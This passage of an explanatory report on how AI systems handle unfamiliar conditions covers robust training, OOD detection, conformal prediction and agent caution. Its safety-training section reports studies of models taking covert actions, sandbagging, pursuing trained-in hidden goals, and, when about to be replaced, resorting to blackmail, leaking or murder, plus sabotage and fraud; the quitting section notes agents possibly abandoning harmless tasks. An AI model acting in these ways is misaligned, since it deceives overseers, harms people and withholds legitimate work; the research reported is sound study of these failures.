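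The prediction also has to beat simpler ones. If 80% of a model's answers survive a change, someone who always predicts "no effect" will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the model. D'Amour and colleagues' method of training copies allows a harder test. A researcher can take ten pairs of models with equal ordinary scores and predict from their internals which of each pair will do worse under a named shift. Random guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. The result would apply only to that shift, so a method that works for pixelated pictures would need another test before anyone used it for a new hospital.

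## Training systems to hold up in new conditions

If a hospital finds that its pneumonia detector relies on the metal tokens in the corner of the X-ray, it will want one that relies on the lungs instead. Ordinary training lowers a model's average error on the training examples, so the model will use the tokens if they reduce that error. Researchers have proposed many other ways to train. Each assumes something about how the new conditions will differ from the old ones, and nobody can check that assumption without data from the new conditions.

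### More varied data

The simplest approach is to train on more varied examples, but the variety has to break the link between the misleading cue and the right answer. Adding X-rays from a second hospital didn't do this for Zech and colleagues' detector, but moving the coin in a few of CoinRun's training levels largely did.

Engineers who can't collect more data can alter what they have, for example by randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring pictures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this data augmentation as a way of removing features. If the brightness of the training X-rays varies at random, a detector gains little from using brightness. Augmentation takes little effort, but the engineers have to guess which features will mislead the system and which carry information. Flipping chest X-rays from left to right would teach the system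 to ignore which side the heart is on, so it could miss the rare patients whose heart is on the right. When the engineers guess wrong, the system can handle the variations it trained on but fail on one they didn't add.

Stopping training early is another simple remedy. It would have worked for the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 that learned most of the insecure-code task before any broader misalignment appeared. But a developer can't tell when to stop from the score on the training task, so they have to keep testing for the unwanted behaviour, which requires knowing what to look for. And if a shortcut is easier to learn than the intended rule, the model may learn the shortcut first, in which case stopping early makes matters worse.

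### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training can accept a high error rate in a small group of cases because that group hardly affects the average. Suppose L_g(θ) is the average loss, a measure of error, of a model with settings θ on group g, and p_g is that group's share of the training data. Ordinary training looks for

min over θ of Σ p_g × L_g(θ)

while worst-case training looks for

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

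More generally, the maximum can run over any set of distributions that the designers want the system to withstand. A hospital might have to choose between these two detectors:

| | Error on fixed scanners (95% of training images) | Error on portable scanners (5%) | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| Detector B | 6% | 10% | 6.2% | 10% |

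Ordinary training selects A, and worst-case training selects B. If portable scanners produce a share p of the images in use, A is wrong on 2% + 38% × p of them and B on 6% + 4% × p, so B is better when p exceeds about 12%. When half the images come from portable scanners, A is wrong on 21% and B on 8%. B's error can't exceed 10% for any mix of the two scanners, provided its error on each stays the same, but it could exceed 10% on a third type of scanner.

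Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Someone has to define the groups and label each training example with its group. If one group has many wrong labels, its loss stays high whatever the model does, and the method keeps giving it weight at the expense of the others. Reweighting also does little for large networks that fit every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who proposed group DRO in 2019, found that it needed strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network fits the training data.

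### Features that keep their meaning

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features whose relation to the right answer is the same in every training environment. Suppose 70% of images with a certain shadow show pneumonia at each of two hospitals, while 40% of images from portable scanners show it at one hospital and 10% at the other. A pneumonia detector trained with IRM should use the shadow and ignore the scanner type. But if the portable-scanner figure were 40% at both hospitals, IRM would not rule out scanner type, and the detector could fail at a third hospital where the figure was different. Researchers therefore need training environments in which the misleading features' relation to the right answer varies, which usually means collecting data from many places.

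The method can also reject a good feature. Suppose a shadow is ten times as common in lungs with pneumonia as in lungs without it, at every hospital. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia about 84% of the time. At the NIH rate of 1.2%, a patient with the shadow has it about 11% of the time. The shadow is an equally good sign of disease in both places, but its relation to pneumonia looks unstable because the pneumonia rates differ. Researchers can avoid this by resampling the data so that all environments have the same rate.

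### Ordinary training in a fair comparison

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of specialised methods, and most papers reported an improvement over ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the comparisons were uneven. They built a test suite called DomainBed, which compared nine methods, including ordinary training, group DRO and IRM, on seven collections of pictures. One collection, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The researchers hid one environment, such as the sketches, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They gave every method the same network and 20 random tries at its settings. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks.

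Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden environments. The best specialised method, CORAL, which makes the statistics of a network's features match across environments, averaged 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The researchers tried three ways of choosing the settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point with any of them. Their ordinary training also beat the best published results on four collections, which they attributed mainly to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

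How researchers chose the settings mattered more than which method they used. In one collection of coloured digits, the colour helps predict the label in some environments but misleads in another, which is hidden during training. When the researchers chose settings using held-back data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used data from the hidden environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could therefore do much better on this task, but finding the right settings required labelled data from the new conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

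They also doubt whether some of the tasks are reasonable, since photographs alone don't provide enough information to learn how to recognise a cartoon. Anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few for training.

Newer methods have done slightly better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on four of the DomainBed collections. With the standard network, ordinary training averaged 59.8% and the best specialised method listed averaged 61.9%, the same as ordinary training of a newer network. IRM averaged 52.2% in this comparison but about 58.7% on the same four collections in 2020, so differences between studies can be larger than the gains reported for new methods.

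*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports larger gains, of 2.1 to 4.2 percentage points, for a method that looks for causal features. Most of the network stayed frozen in that experiment, and ordinary training scored 62.2% on PACS, whereas it scored 85.7% in 2020. The gains might be smaller against a stronger baseline.

### Keeping what pretraining taught

The results change when the network has already learned from a large part of the internet. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on five DomainBed collections with a version of CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. Before any further training, they measured how closely the model matched each test picture to the text of its correct label. They then reported accuracy separately for well-matched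 and poorly matched pictures.

| Further training | Well-matched pictures | Poorly matched pictures | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| With labelled pictures from the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary further training made the model worse in new environments than no further training. CLIPood and MIRO, which keep the network close to its pretrained state, did much better. MPA, which averages the network's weights over training, also helped. Teterwak and colleagues used the training settings that each method's inventors recommended, so a careful search for better settings might have narrowed the gap, as it did in 2020. Still, the 12.6-point gap is far larger than any method's gain then. A team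 that adapts a pretrained model should at least compare the result with the unadapted model.

On the poorly matched pictures, the best methods still scored 18.6 points below a model trained with labelled examples from the test environment, compared with 6.3 points below on the well-matched ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly preserve what the model learned in pretraining and add few new features that carry over to new environments.

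### Simulated variation and deliberate attacks

Robots can practise in a simulator, where engineers control the conditions. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for friction, weight and similar properties for each practice run. If the real robot behaves like something within the range, its policy should work. A wide range takes more practice and can produce an overly cautious policy, such as one that makes the robot walk on carpet as slowly as it would on ice. The typical sign of failure is a robot that succeeds everywhere in the simulator but falls over on the real floor, because the simulator left something out. Simulators learned from data also have this problem. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) notes that they predict poorly in situations their data didn't cover, while practice on real robots is expensive, dangerous and rarely includes the unusual events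 that may matter most.

Adversarial training replaces random variation with a search for the most damaging change within some limit. For pictures, the training looks for

min over θ of the average, over examples x, of max over allowed changes δ of loss(x + δ).

Adversarial training searches, for each picture, for the small change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed picture. If the search takes seven steps, training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. It can also reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. In a 2017 experiment on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, Aleksander Madry and colleagues raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to about 46%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. The protection covers only the kind and size of change used in training, which excludes attacks such as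 rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object.

Robots can train against an opponent too, such as one that pushes the robot at its weakest moment or falsifies its sensor readings. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods for reinforcement learning under the same conditions. Its main test covered 14 robust methods and six standard ones, with 220 combinations of type and strength of change, in simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. Each policy was scored on a scale where fixed reference results for the task count as 0 and 100.

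The robust methods did better by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of change and 5.1 points at the strongest. Both groups did worse as the changes grew. Part of the advantage came from the quality of the underlying learning algorithms rather than from training for robustness.

A method's stated purpose did not reliably predict where it would do best. The researchers classify ATLA-SA as a defence against disturbed observations, but it also did best when something altered the robot's actions. Domain randomisation, which is meant for changes in physics, did best under those changes and also under delays. Methods that learned from a fixed set of recorded data did little better than their ordinary versions, perhaps because the recordings covered too few of the changes.

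Chen and colleagues then combined several changes at once, using the strongest method trained in the simulator and the strongest trained on recordings. Both fell below half of their undisturbed scores, and the combination was worse than any single change in it. So good results on separate changes don't justify a claim about several at once. Which changes were hardest also depended on the task. Delays lowered the walking robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes it fall. For π0.5, the robot policy also tested in LIBERO-Pro2.0, a strong change in gravity lowered performance by only 5%, while blurring the camera image lowered it by 67%.

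A system can also score well while moving unsafely. In a simulated drawer-opening task, ordinary domain randomisation matched the 99.6% performance of a method designed for safety. The safer method stayed within the limits on joint movement in 84% of its runs, while domain randomisation never did.

### Adapting during use

A system can also adjust itself once it is in use under new conditions. A detector might rescale its internal numbers to suit a brighter scanner, or train further on its own most confident answers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this approach promising because nobody has to guess the shift in advance.

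This method works only if the unlabelled inputs show what has changed, which they don't in the ruler example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues. If a detector trains on confident answers that are wrong, it becomes more confident in them, and the first outward sign may be rising confidence with falling accuracy. Every update also creates a new version that earlier tests didn't cover. A hospital could limit the damage by allowing only a few kinds of adjustment, keeping the original detector, and having a radiologist check a sample of images after each change.

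### Whether safety training carries over

The examples in a language model's safety training can't cover everything users will ask. OpenAI's method of deliberative alignment is meant to make this training carry over to new requests by teaching the model to reason about written rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) outlines the first steps. Researchers collect harmless and harmful prompts, find the policy that applies to each, and train a model on examples that contain reasoning and an answer. The model that writes the examples is given the policy, but the model in training isn't, so it has to learn the policy well enough to recall it.

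The 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to covert actions. The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to be very different from the training examples. In one kind of test, a model had a reason to do badly on purpose. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into it.

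A rate of 0.4% still means one covert action in every 250 runs. The researchers designed the tests to provoke such actions, and part of the fall may come from models recognising the tests, so the rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Further attempts to provoke misbehaviour succeeded after the training, so the low average doesn't rule out much higher rates in particular situations.

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, provide a related check rather than a replication, since they made their own version of deliberative alignment for an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, and used different tests. In one set of scenarios, an email agent about to be replaced can turn to blackmail, leaking information or murder. The original model took such actions in 79.1% of runs. After deliberative alignment, the rate was 11.6% when the model learned by imitating examples and 25.1% when it learned by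 reinforcement. The improvement carried over from training, which consisted entirely of single exchanges in a chat, to agents working through several steps.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the rate to 3.8% by training the model on pairs of tasks that differed in one important fact, such as whether the agent had permission, so the model had to learn what made an action wrong. The improvement was much smaller on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. The harm score there fell only from 22.6 to 14.8. A developer who ran only the first test would have greatly overestimated how far the training carried over.

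Training on situations that resemble a test is especially likely to make the test results misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to their tests, in which the model behaved well. Misalignment in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, it fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios similar to the tests did little to improve the model's behaviour in a separate automated audit.

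Anthropic then tried training examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These were much less like the tests, where the model itself has to act. A small set of them improved test results as much as about 28 times as much training data that closely resembled the tests, and it also gave the best results in the audit. Anthropic designed both the training and the tests, so an outside check would be valuable.

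Other training far from the intended use has had less effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One had been trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, another on documents about systems behaving badly, and the third on neither. After further training in mathematics and coding, the copies differed in the expected order on questions resembling the documents, but their average scores on tests with agents weren't significantly different.

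Kutasov and colleagues found a larger effect from documents about Claude's written principles combined with stories of admirable AI systems, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The two results are compatible. The documents differed, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, which could matter if documents work mainly by changing what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical later training can end up with different values if they are first trained on different documents. This is another case of underspecification, which the researchers use to steer the model.

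Smaller shifts from the training conditions cause fewer problems. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model trained to respect one overall budget also respected separate limits for each account, and it used extra permission when given it. Moving from chat to action is harder. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four safety-trained models as agents, and all scored poorly on safety. Further training for agent tasks helped greatly, and 84% of the gain survived later training for helpfulness.

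Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks than ability. If a drone is flying to a target behind a restricted area and the target moves a metre to the left, the direct route hardly changes, but the shortest safe route may switch to the other side of the area. A system learning the safe route therefore has to learn a more abrupt relationship between task and behaviour from the same number of examples. For a simple class of control problems, they proved that the best safe controller can change far more sharply with the task than the best controller that ignores safety. In experiments with simulated drones and a language model doing customer-management work, agents learned equally well from safe and unsafe teachers on the training tasks, but on new tasks they copied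 the safe teacher less accurately than the unsafe one.

If Slutzky and colleagues are right, success on new tasks is weak evidence of safety on those tasks, and researchers need to measure the two separately. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes experiments in which leading models still sabotaged code and assisted fraud. These are case studies, so they don't establish how often models behave this way.

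### The case for ever broader training

Someone could object that most of this work will soon be unnecessary. Which situations are unfamiliar depends on the training data, so if developers keep broadening that data, fewer situations will be unfamiliar, and ordinary training will handle the rest.

The best evidence comes from vision-language models. OpenAI's original CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures. Without training on ImageNet examples, it matched a standard classifier's 76.2% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On ObjectNet's unusual photographs, it scored 72.3%, compared with 32.6% for the standard classifier. In 2022, Alex Fang, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues traced this robustness mainly to the diversity of the training pictures, rather than to the captions, the training method or the amount of data. No specialised method in DomainBed produced an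 improvement nearly that large.

But including a situation in the data doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. Teterwak and colleagues searched 400 million training pictures for the closest match to each test picture. Having a close match was only a weak predictor of accuracy, while how well the model had connected the picture with its label was a strong one. On poorly matched wildlife photographs, the best method reached 24.9%. A model also trained on labelled photographs from the test locations reached 83.2%, so the task was learnable but needed data from those locations.

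The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the amount of data. If a street scene has ten features, such as the weather and the type of road, and each can take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations. A billion training scenes could include every value of every feature many times and still miss at least 90% of the combinations. The missing combinations don't matter if a system can handle each feature separately and put the results together. Results on the combined changes in RobustRLlib suggest that current robot policies often can't do this, although the two methods tested hadn't trained on all of those changes separately.

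The world also changes after training. If a developer retrains a model every three months, each new kind of vehicle or fraud stays unfamiliar to the model for about six weeks on average, even if the new data covers it perfectly. Some cases also remain ambiguous no matter how much data there is, such as the vase in front of Plaut's coffee robot.

A company can partly measure whether broader data is closing the gap. Under the Good-Turing rule, the chance that the next situation is of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of situations seen. If a robot company has recorded a million situations and 5,000 kinds appear only once, about 0.5% of new situations will be of an unseen kind. If the company doubles its records and 9,000 kinds now appear once, the figure falls only to 0.45%, so broader data is helping slowly. The estimate depends on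 how the company sorts situations into kinds, and it leaves out kinds that didn't exist when the company made the records.

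## Recognising unfamiliar situations and acting cautiously in them

More training data makes unfamiliar situations rarer, but even with a million recorded situations, about one in every 200 that the robot company's robots meet would be of a kind not yet seen. If the robots could recognise those situations, they could ask a person for help or do something safe. But detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs, and sometimes there is nobody to ask or no safe thing to do.

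### How OOD detectors work

Most OOD detectors calculate a number for each input and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The simplest use a classifier's own confidence. An image classifier gives each possible answer k a score ℓₖ, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ)

Some detectors flag an input when its highest probability is low, and others when its highest logit is low. These can give different results. Suppose the logits for "pneumonia" and "healthy" are 10 and 4 on one X-ray and 3 and −3 on another. The probability of pneumonia is 99.8% for both, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. But the highest logit falls from 10 to 3, which suggests that the second image matches the network's learned features less strongly.

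Other detectors measure distance. Just before it calculates the logits, the network represents the image as a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, its features. The Mahalanobis distance d compares these features, z, with the average features μ of the nearest class:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ records how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. If a feature varies independently of the others, a value 2 units from the average adds 4 to d² when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.04 when it is 10.

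A third kind of detector measures disagreement between separately trained models. If two models both give pneumonia a probability of 50%, the image is probably ambiguous. If one gives 100% and the other gives 0%, the average is also 50%, but the training data evidently didn't determine how to classify such an image.

Dietterich also describes a 1992 self-driving van whose network predicted the steering angle and tried to reproduce the camera image. A poor copy was a warning not to trust the steering angle. He says very few people can make this work with deep networks, which tend to learn to copy any image, even unfamiliar ones.

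Researchers usually score OOD detectors by AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections, except that the detector has to pick out novel inputs instead of pneumonia images. In one test that Dietterich reports, a classifier learned 80 of the 100 categories in a set of small pictures, and the detectors had to spot pictures from the other 20. A detector using the classifier's highest logit scored 0.72, and one using its highest probability scored 0.67. Two distance-based methods scored 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing.

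Dietterich's explanation is that the networks respond to missing familiar features and ignore strange new ones. A network that wasn't trained on elephants might flag one because its head doesn't activate any features the network has learned. The trunk and tusks would make no difference. A network that was trained on elephants would accept one with wings as ordinary, and might raise a false alarm for an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree.

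### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one case in 1,000 is novel, and a much better detector catches 95% of novel cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. Of 100,000 cases, 100 are novel, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar cases. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct.

In general, if the detector catches a share r of novel cases, has a false-alarm rate f, and meets novel cases at a rate π, the share of alarms that are right is

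rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. As with the pneumonia detectors, AUROC does not show this problem.

The alarms may still be worth checking. If each check takes five minutes, finding one novel case takes a person about four and a half hours. That time is well spent if the case is the first sign of a new lung disease, but not if it is an oddly shaped parcel.

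The total number of alarms can also be more informative than any single alarm. At 1,000 cases a day, this detector would normally raise about 51 alarms, give or take 7. If a new disease then made up 5% of the cases, it would raise about 95. A hospital could notice that increase within a day, even though half of the alarms would be false.

### What a detector can learn from familiar cases alone

An out-of-distribution detector usually has to learn without examples of what it should detect. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 paper, studies when this is possible. It counts detection as learnable if, with enough familiar training data, the detector gets as close as desired to the best performance its family of rules allows, whatever novel cases it meets within a given range.

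No algorithm can reliably detect novel cases in general if they can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose 1% of ordinary X-rays show a certain shadow. A detector should flag X-rays with that shadow if a common new disease always produces it, but let them pass if no new disease does. The training images are the same in both situations, so they can't show which rule is right.

Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap. A hospital may have seen patients with a lung measurement of 1.1 and 1.3 but none with 1.2. The next patient, at 1.2, could be an ordinary case that hadn't turned up yet, or could have a new disease that produces exactly the values in the gaps. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that knowing there is no overlap isn't enough for detection, even for an algorithm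 that can keep collecting familiar examples until it decides to stop.

They also proved that detection is possible if every novel case is at least some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can flag everything at least τ away from all its training examples. It never misses a novel case, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. But filling that region can take a huge amount of data. If ten examples are enough to cover the range of one measurement, covering every combination of ten measurements takes ten billion examples.

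Detection is also possible without a gap between familiar and novel cases, if the two don't overlap and the probability of one or the other changes gradually. This may help explain why detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks despite the negative theorems. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. A research proposal should therefore state how it expects novel cases to differ from familiar ones, and test the detector on several kinds of difference.

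### The objection that detectors answer the wrong questions

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods have a more basic fault, which is that they don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its known answers applies, and a feature distance measures whether the input produces unusual features.

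In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. The network hadn't needed to learn any features that separate dogs from cats, so the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. A detector that used the Mahalanobis distance to flag the dogs as unfamiliar had an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

Larger classifiers had similar problems. The researchers tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar pictures through. On average, confidence-based detectors also let through more than 60% of the novel ones. The detectors also mistook ordinary photographs of several objects for novel ones, because the classifiers were unsure which object to name. They could barely tell the two kinds of photograph apart, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

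To find out how much a better detector could help, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel pictures, although a real detector would never have the novel ones to train on. Even with the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest set. Using only the features most useful for spotting one set of novel pictures raised the distance method's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but it made the method worse at spotting other sets.

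The common remedies also have weaknesses. One is to treat disagreement among a group of models as a sign that an input is novel, but models trained on more data from familiar situations tend to agree more, even on novel inputs. Another is to give the classifier an extra answer, "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines.

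Engineers can also train the classifier to be unsure about a large collection of pictures from outside its categories. Du's *Teach AI What It Doesn’t Know* describes methods that generate artificial outliers for this purpose. In Li and colleagues' experiment with real outside pictures, this training improved the detection of most new categories but reduced accuracy on altered pictures of familiar categories by more than 10%. A hospital that trained a classifier this way to detect new diseases might therefore find it less accurate on images from a new scanner.

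Whether an input is novel often matters less than whether the system will get it wrong. A classifier may read most images from a new scanner correctly, so flagging them all would waste radiologists' time. It may also miss a faint pneumonia on an ordinary image. Some of what Li and colleagues count as errors would therefore be useful to a hospital, since an ambiguous image deserves a second reader wherever it came from. But a classifier that confidently calls a new disease "healthy" has failed to detect both the unfamiliar input and its own mistake.

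Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers should ask whether the whole robot will still do its job. A delivery drone may fly on safely if it fails to recognise a tree far from its route, but failing to recognise a pedestrian where it is about to land could be disastrous.

One practical measure is the error rate on the cases a system keeps after handing over a fixed share. Suppose a classifier makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 images and passes the 100 it is least sure about to a radiologist. If those 100 include 40 of the mistakes, the error rate on the other 900 is 1.1%. If the classifier had picked the 100 at random, the error rate on the rest would still be about 5%. Researchers can calculate this measure separately for familiar and unfamiliar images, and they don't have to decide which flagged images were truly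 novel.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and a guarantee of how often the set contains the right one. A hospital that wanted sets with a 90% guarantee could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 19 X-rays with known diagnoses that the classifier didn't train on.
2. Give each X-ray a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right diagnosis, so a high score means the classifier did badly.
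3. Sort the scores and use the 18th lowest as the threshold.
4. For a new X-ray, calculate the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were right, and list every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. If the classifier gives a new image 55% for pneumonia, 30% for fluid around the lung, 10% for a collapsed lung and 5% for healthy, the set contains pneumonia and fluid around the lung.

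Scoring the right diagnosis for the new image in the same way brings the total to 20 scores. The new score is equally likely to be in any position from lowest to highest, so the probability that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, which gives the 90% guarantee. For n known cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This works even with a bad classifier, but the sets become large. Huang (2026) notes in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* that a poor model tends to produce uninformative sets, and proposes having a small model pass its difficult inputs to a larger one.

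The 90% is an average over all patients. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for only 54% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients and 94% of the other, common cases, and still average 90%. The method also can't list a disease that isn't among the classifier's possible answers.

The counting argument assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could arrive is equally probable. A new scanner breaks this assumption because the cases after its installation differ from those before it. If the change moves a share p of future cases, as in the formula from the first section, the miss rate can rise by as much as p.

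In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a correction for shifts in which only the inputs change. It weights each known case by that kind of case's share of future cases divided by its share of known cases. If portable scanners made up 5% of the known images but will make up 50% of future ones, each portable image counts ten times and each of the others about half. The method requires good estimates of the weights, and it cannot help with kinds of image that are absent from the known cases.

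Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès suggested a different fix in 2021, which adjusts the allowed miss rate after every case. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, the allowed rate falls by 0.9 percentage points after a miss, which makes the next prediction sets larger, and rises by 0.1 points after a success. These changes cancel out when one case in ten is a miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate on target under almost any shift. However, the system has to learn the right answer after each case, so the method suits a car better than a hospital. Some of the misses could also be fatal even when the average is on target.

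The same counting can set an OOD detector's threshold so that the detector raises false alarms on at most 5% of exchangeable familiar cases, but it gives no guarantee about how many novel cases the detector misses.

### Agents that ask for help

Plaut and his coauthors have tested whether agents behave better when they recognise uncertainty. They started with the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin, and let it ask a mentor for help.

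Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that asking for help consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. The researchers found signs that this state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, no detector using only that state could have detected that the coin had moved.

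In a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut summarises, once the agent asked for help, the mentor took over for the rest of the level. The researchers varied how readily the agent asked under each method and compared the methods' average scores. As a baseline, they decided at random at the start of each level whether the agent would ask.

The two best methods were simple, and even they had only moderate success. One decided at random at each step whether to ask for help, and the other asked when the agent's highest action probability was below a threshold. Two more elaborate methods, a group of models and a method that learns a boundary around familiar data, didn't beat the random baseline.

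Asking at random at each step does well because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 39% chance of asking at least once, while one still playing after 500 steps has a 99% chance of having asked. Asking late works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. It would be useless if the wall killed the agent, and Plaut suggests making that change in a future test.

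Language models have a confidence signal too. Plaut and his coauthors gave 15 of them multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. In models trained for chat, these probabilities were badly calibrated, and more capable models were no better calibrated. But the probabilities helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, especially in more capable models. Suppose a model gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. The figures are miscalibrated, but a threshold of 85% would catch every mistake. A company would need labelled examples to find that threshold, and the right threshold might change with the questions.

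### Telling language models to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a simpler form of caution on 12 language models from 2024 and 2025. The models worked as agents on 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

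Each model did the tasks under three versions of the instructions: the ordinary one, one with an added sentence saying that the model could quit, and one with a list of situations in which it must quit. A colleague who didn't know which tasks the researchers would use wrote the list, which included being unable to rule out harm from any possible action and needing more information to act safely. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

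Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. Telling them when they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Safety, ordinary instructions | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness, ordinary instructions | Helpfulness, told when to quit | Tasks quit when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
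| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

GPT-5 with ordinary instructions was safer than nine of the other eleven models with instructions on when to quit. So quitting is only one way for an agent to be safe, and more capable agents may need it less.

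The experiment doesn't establish that quitting caused the improvement. The list also told the models to worry about harm, which might have made them more careful even if they couldn't quit. Plaut acknowledges that the study lacked a control condition, in which the models would be told to be careful without mention of quitting, and plans to add one.

The small loss of helpfulness also may not carry over to ordinary work. All the tasks were designed to contain something unclear and risky, so quitting was often sensible. The study didn't measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon a clear and harmless task. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of these tasks, and a company would want to know how often it would quit ordinary ones. The instructions are very easy to add, so a company could find out by running the agent with them on a few hundred past tasks.

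### Learning when one mistake is final

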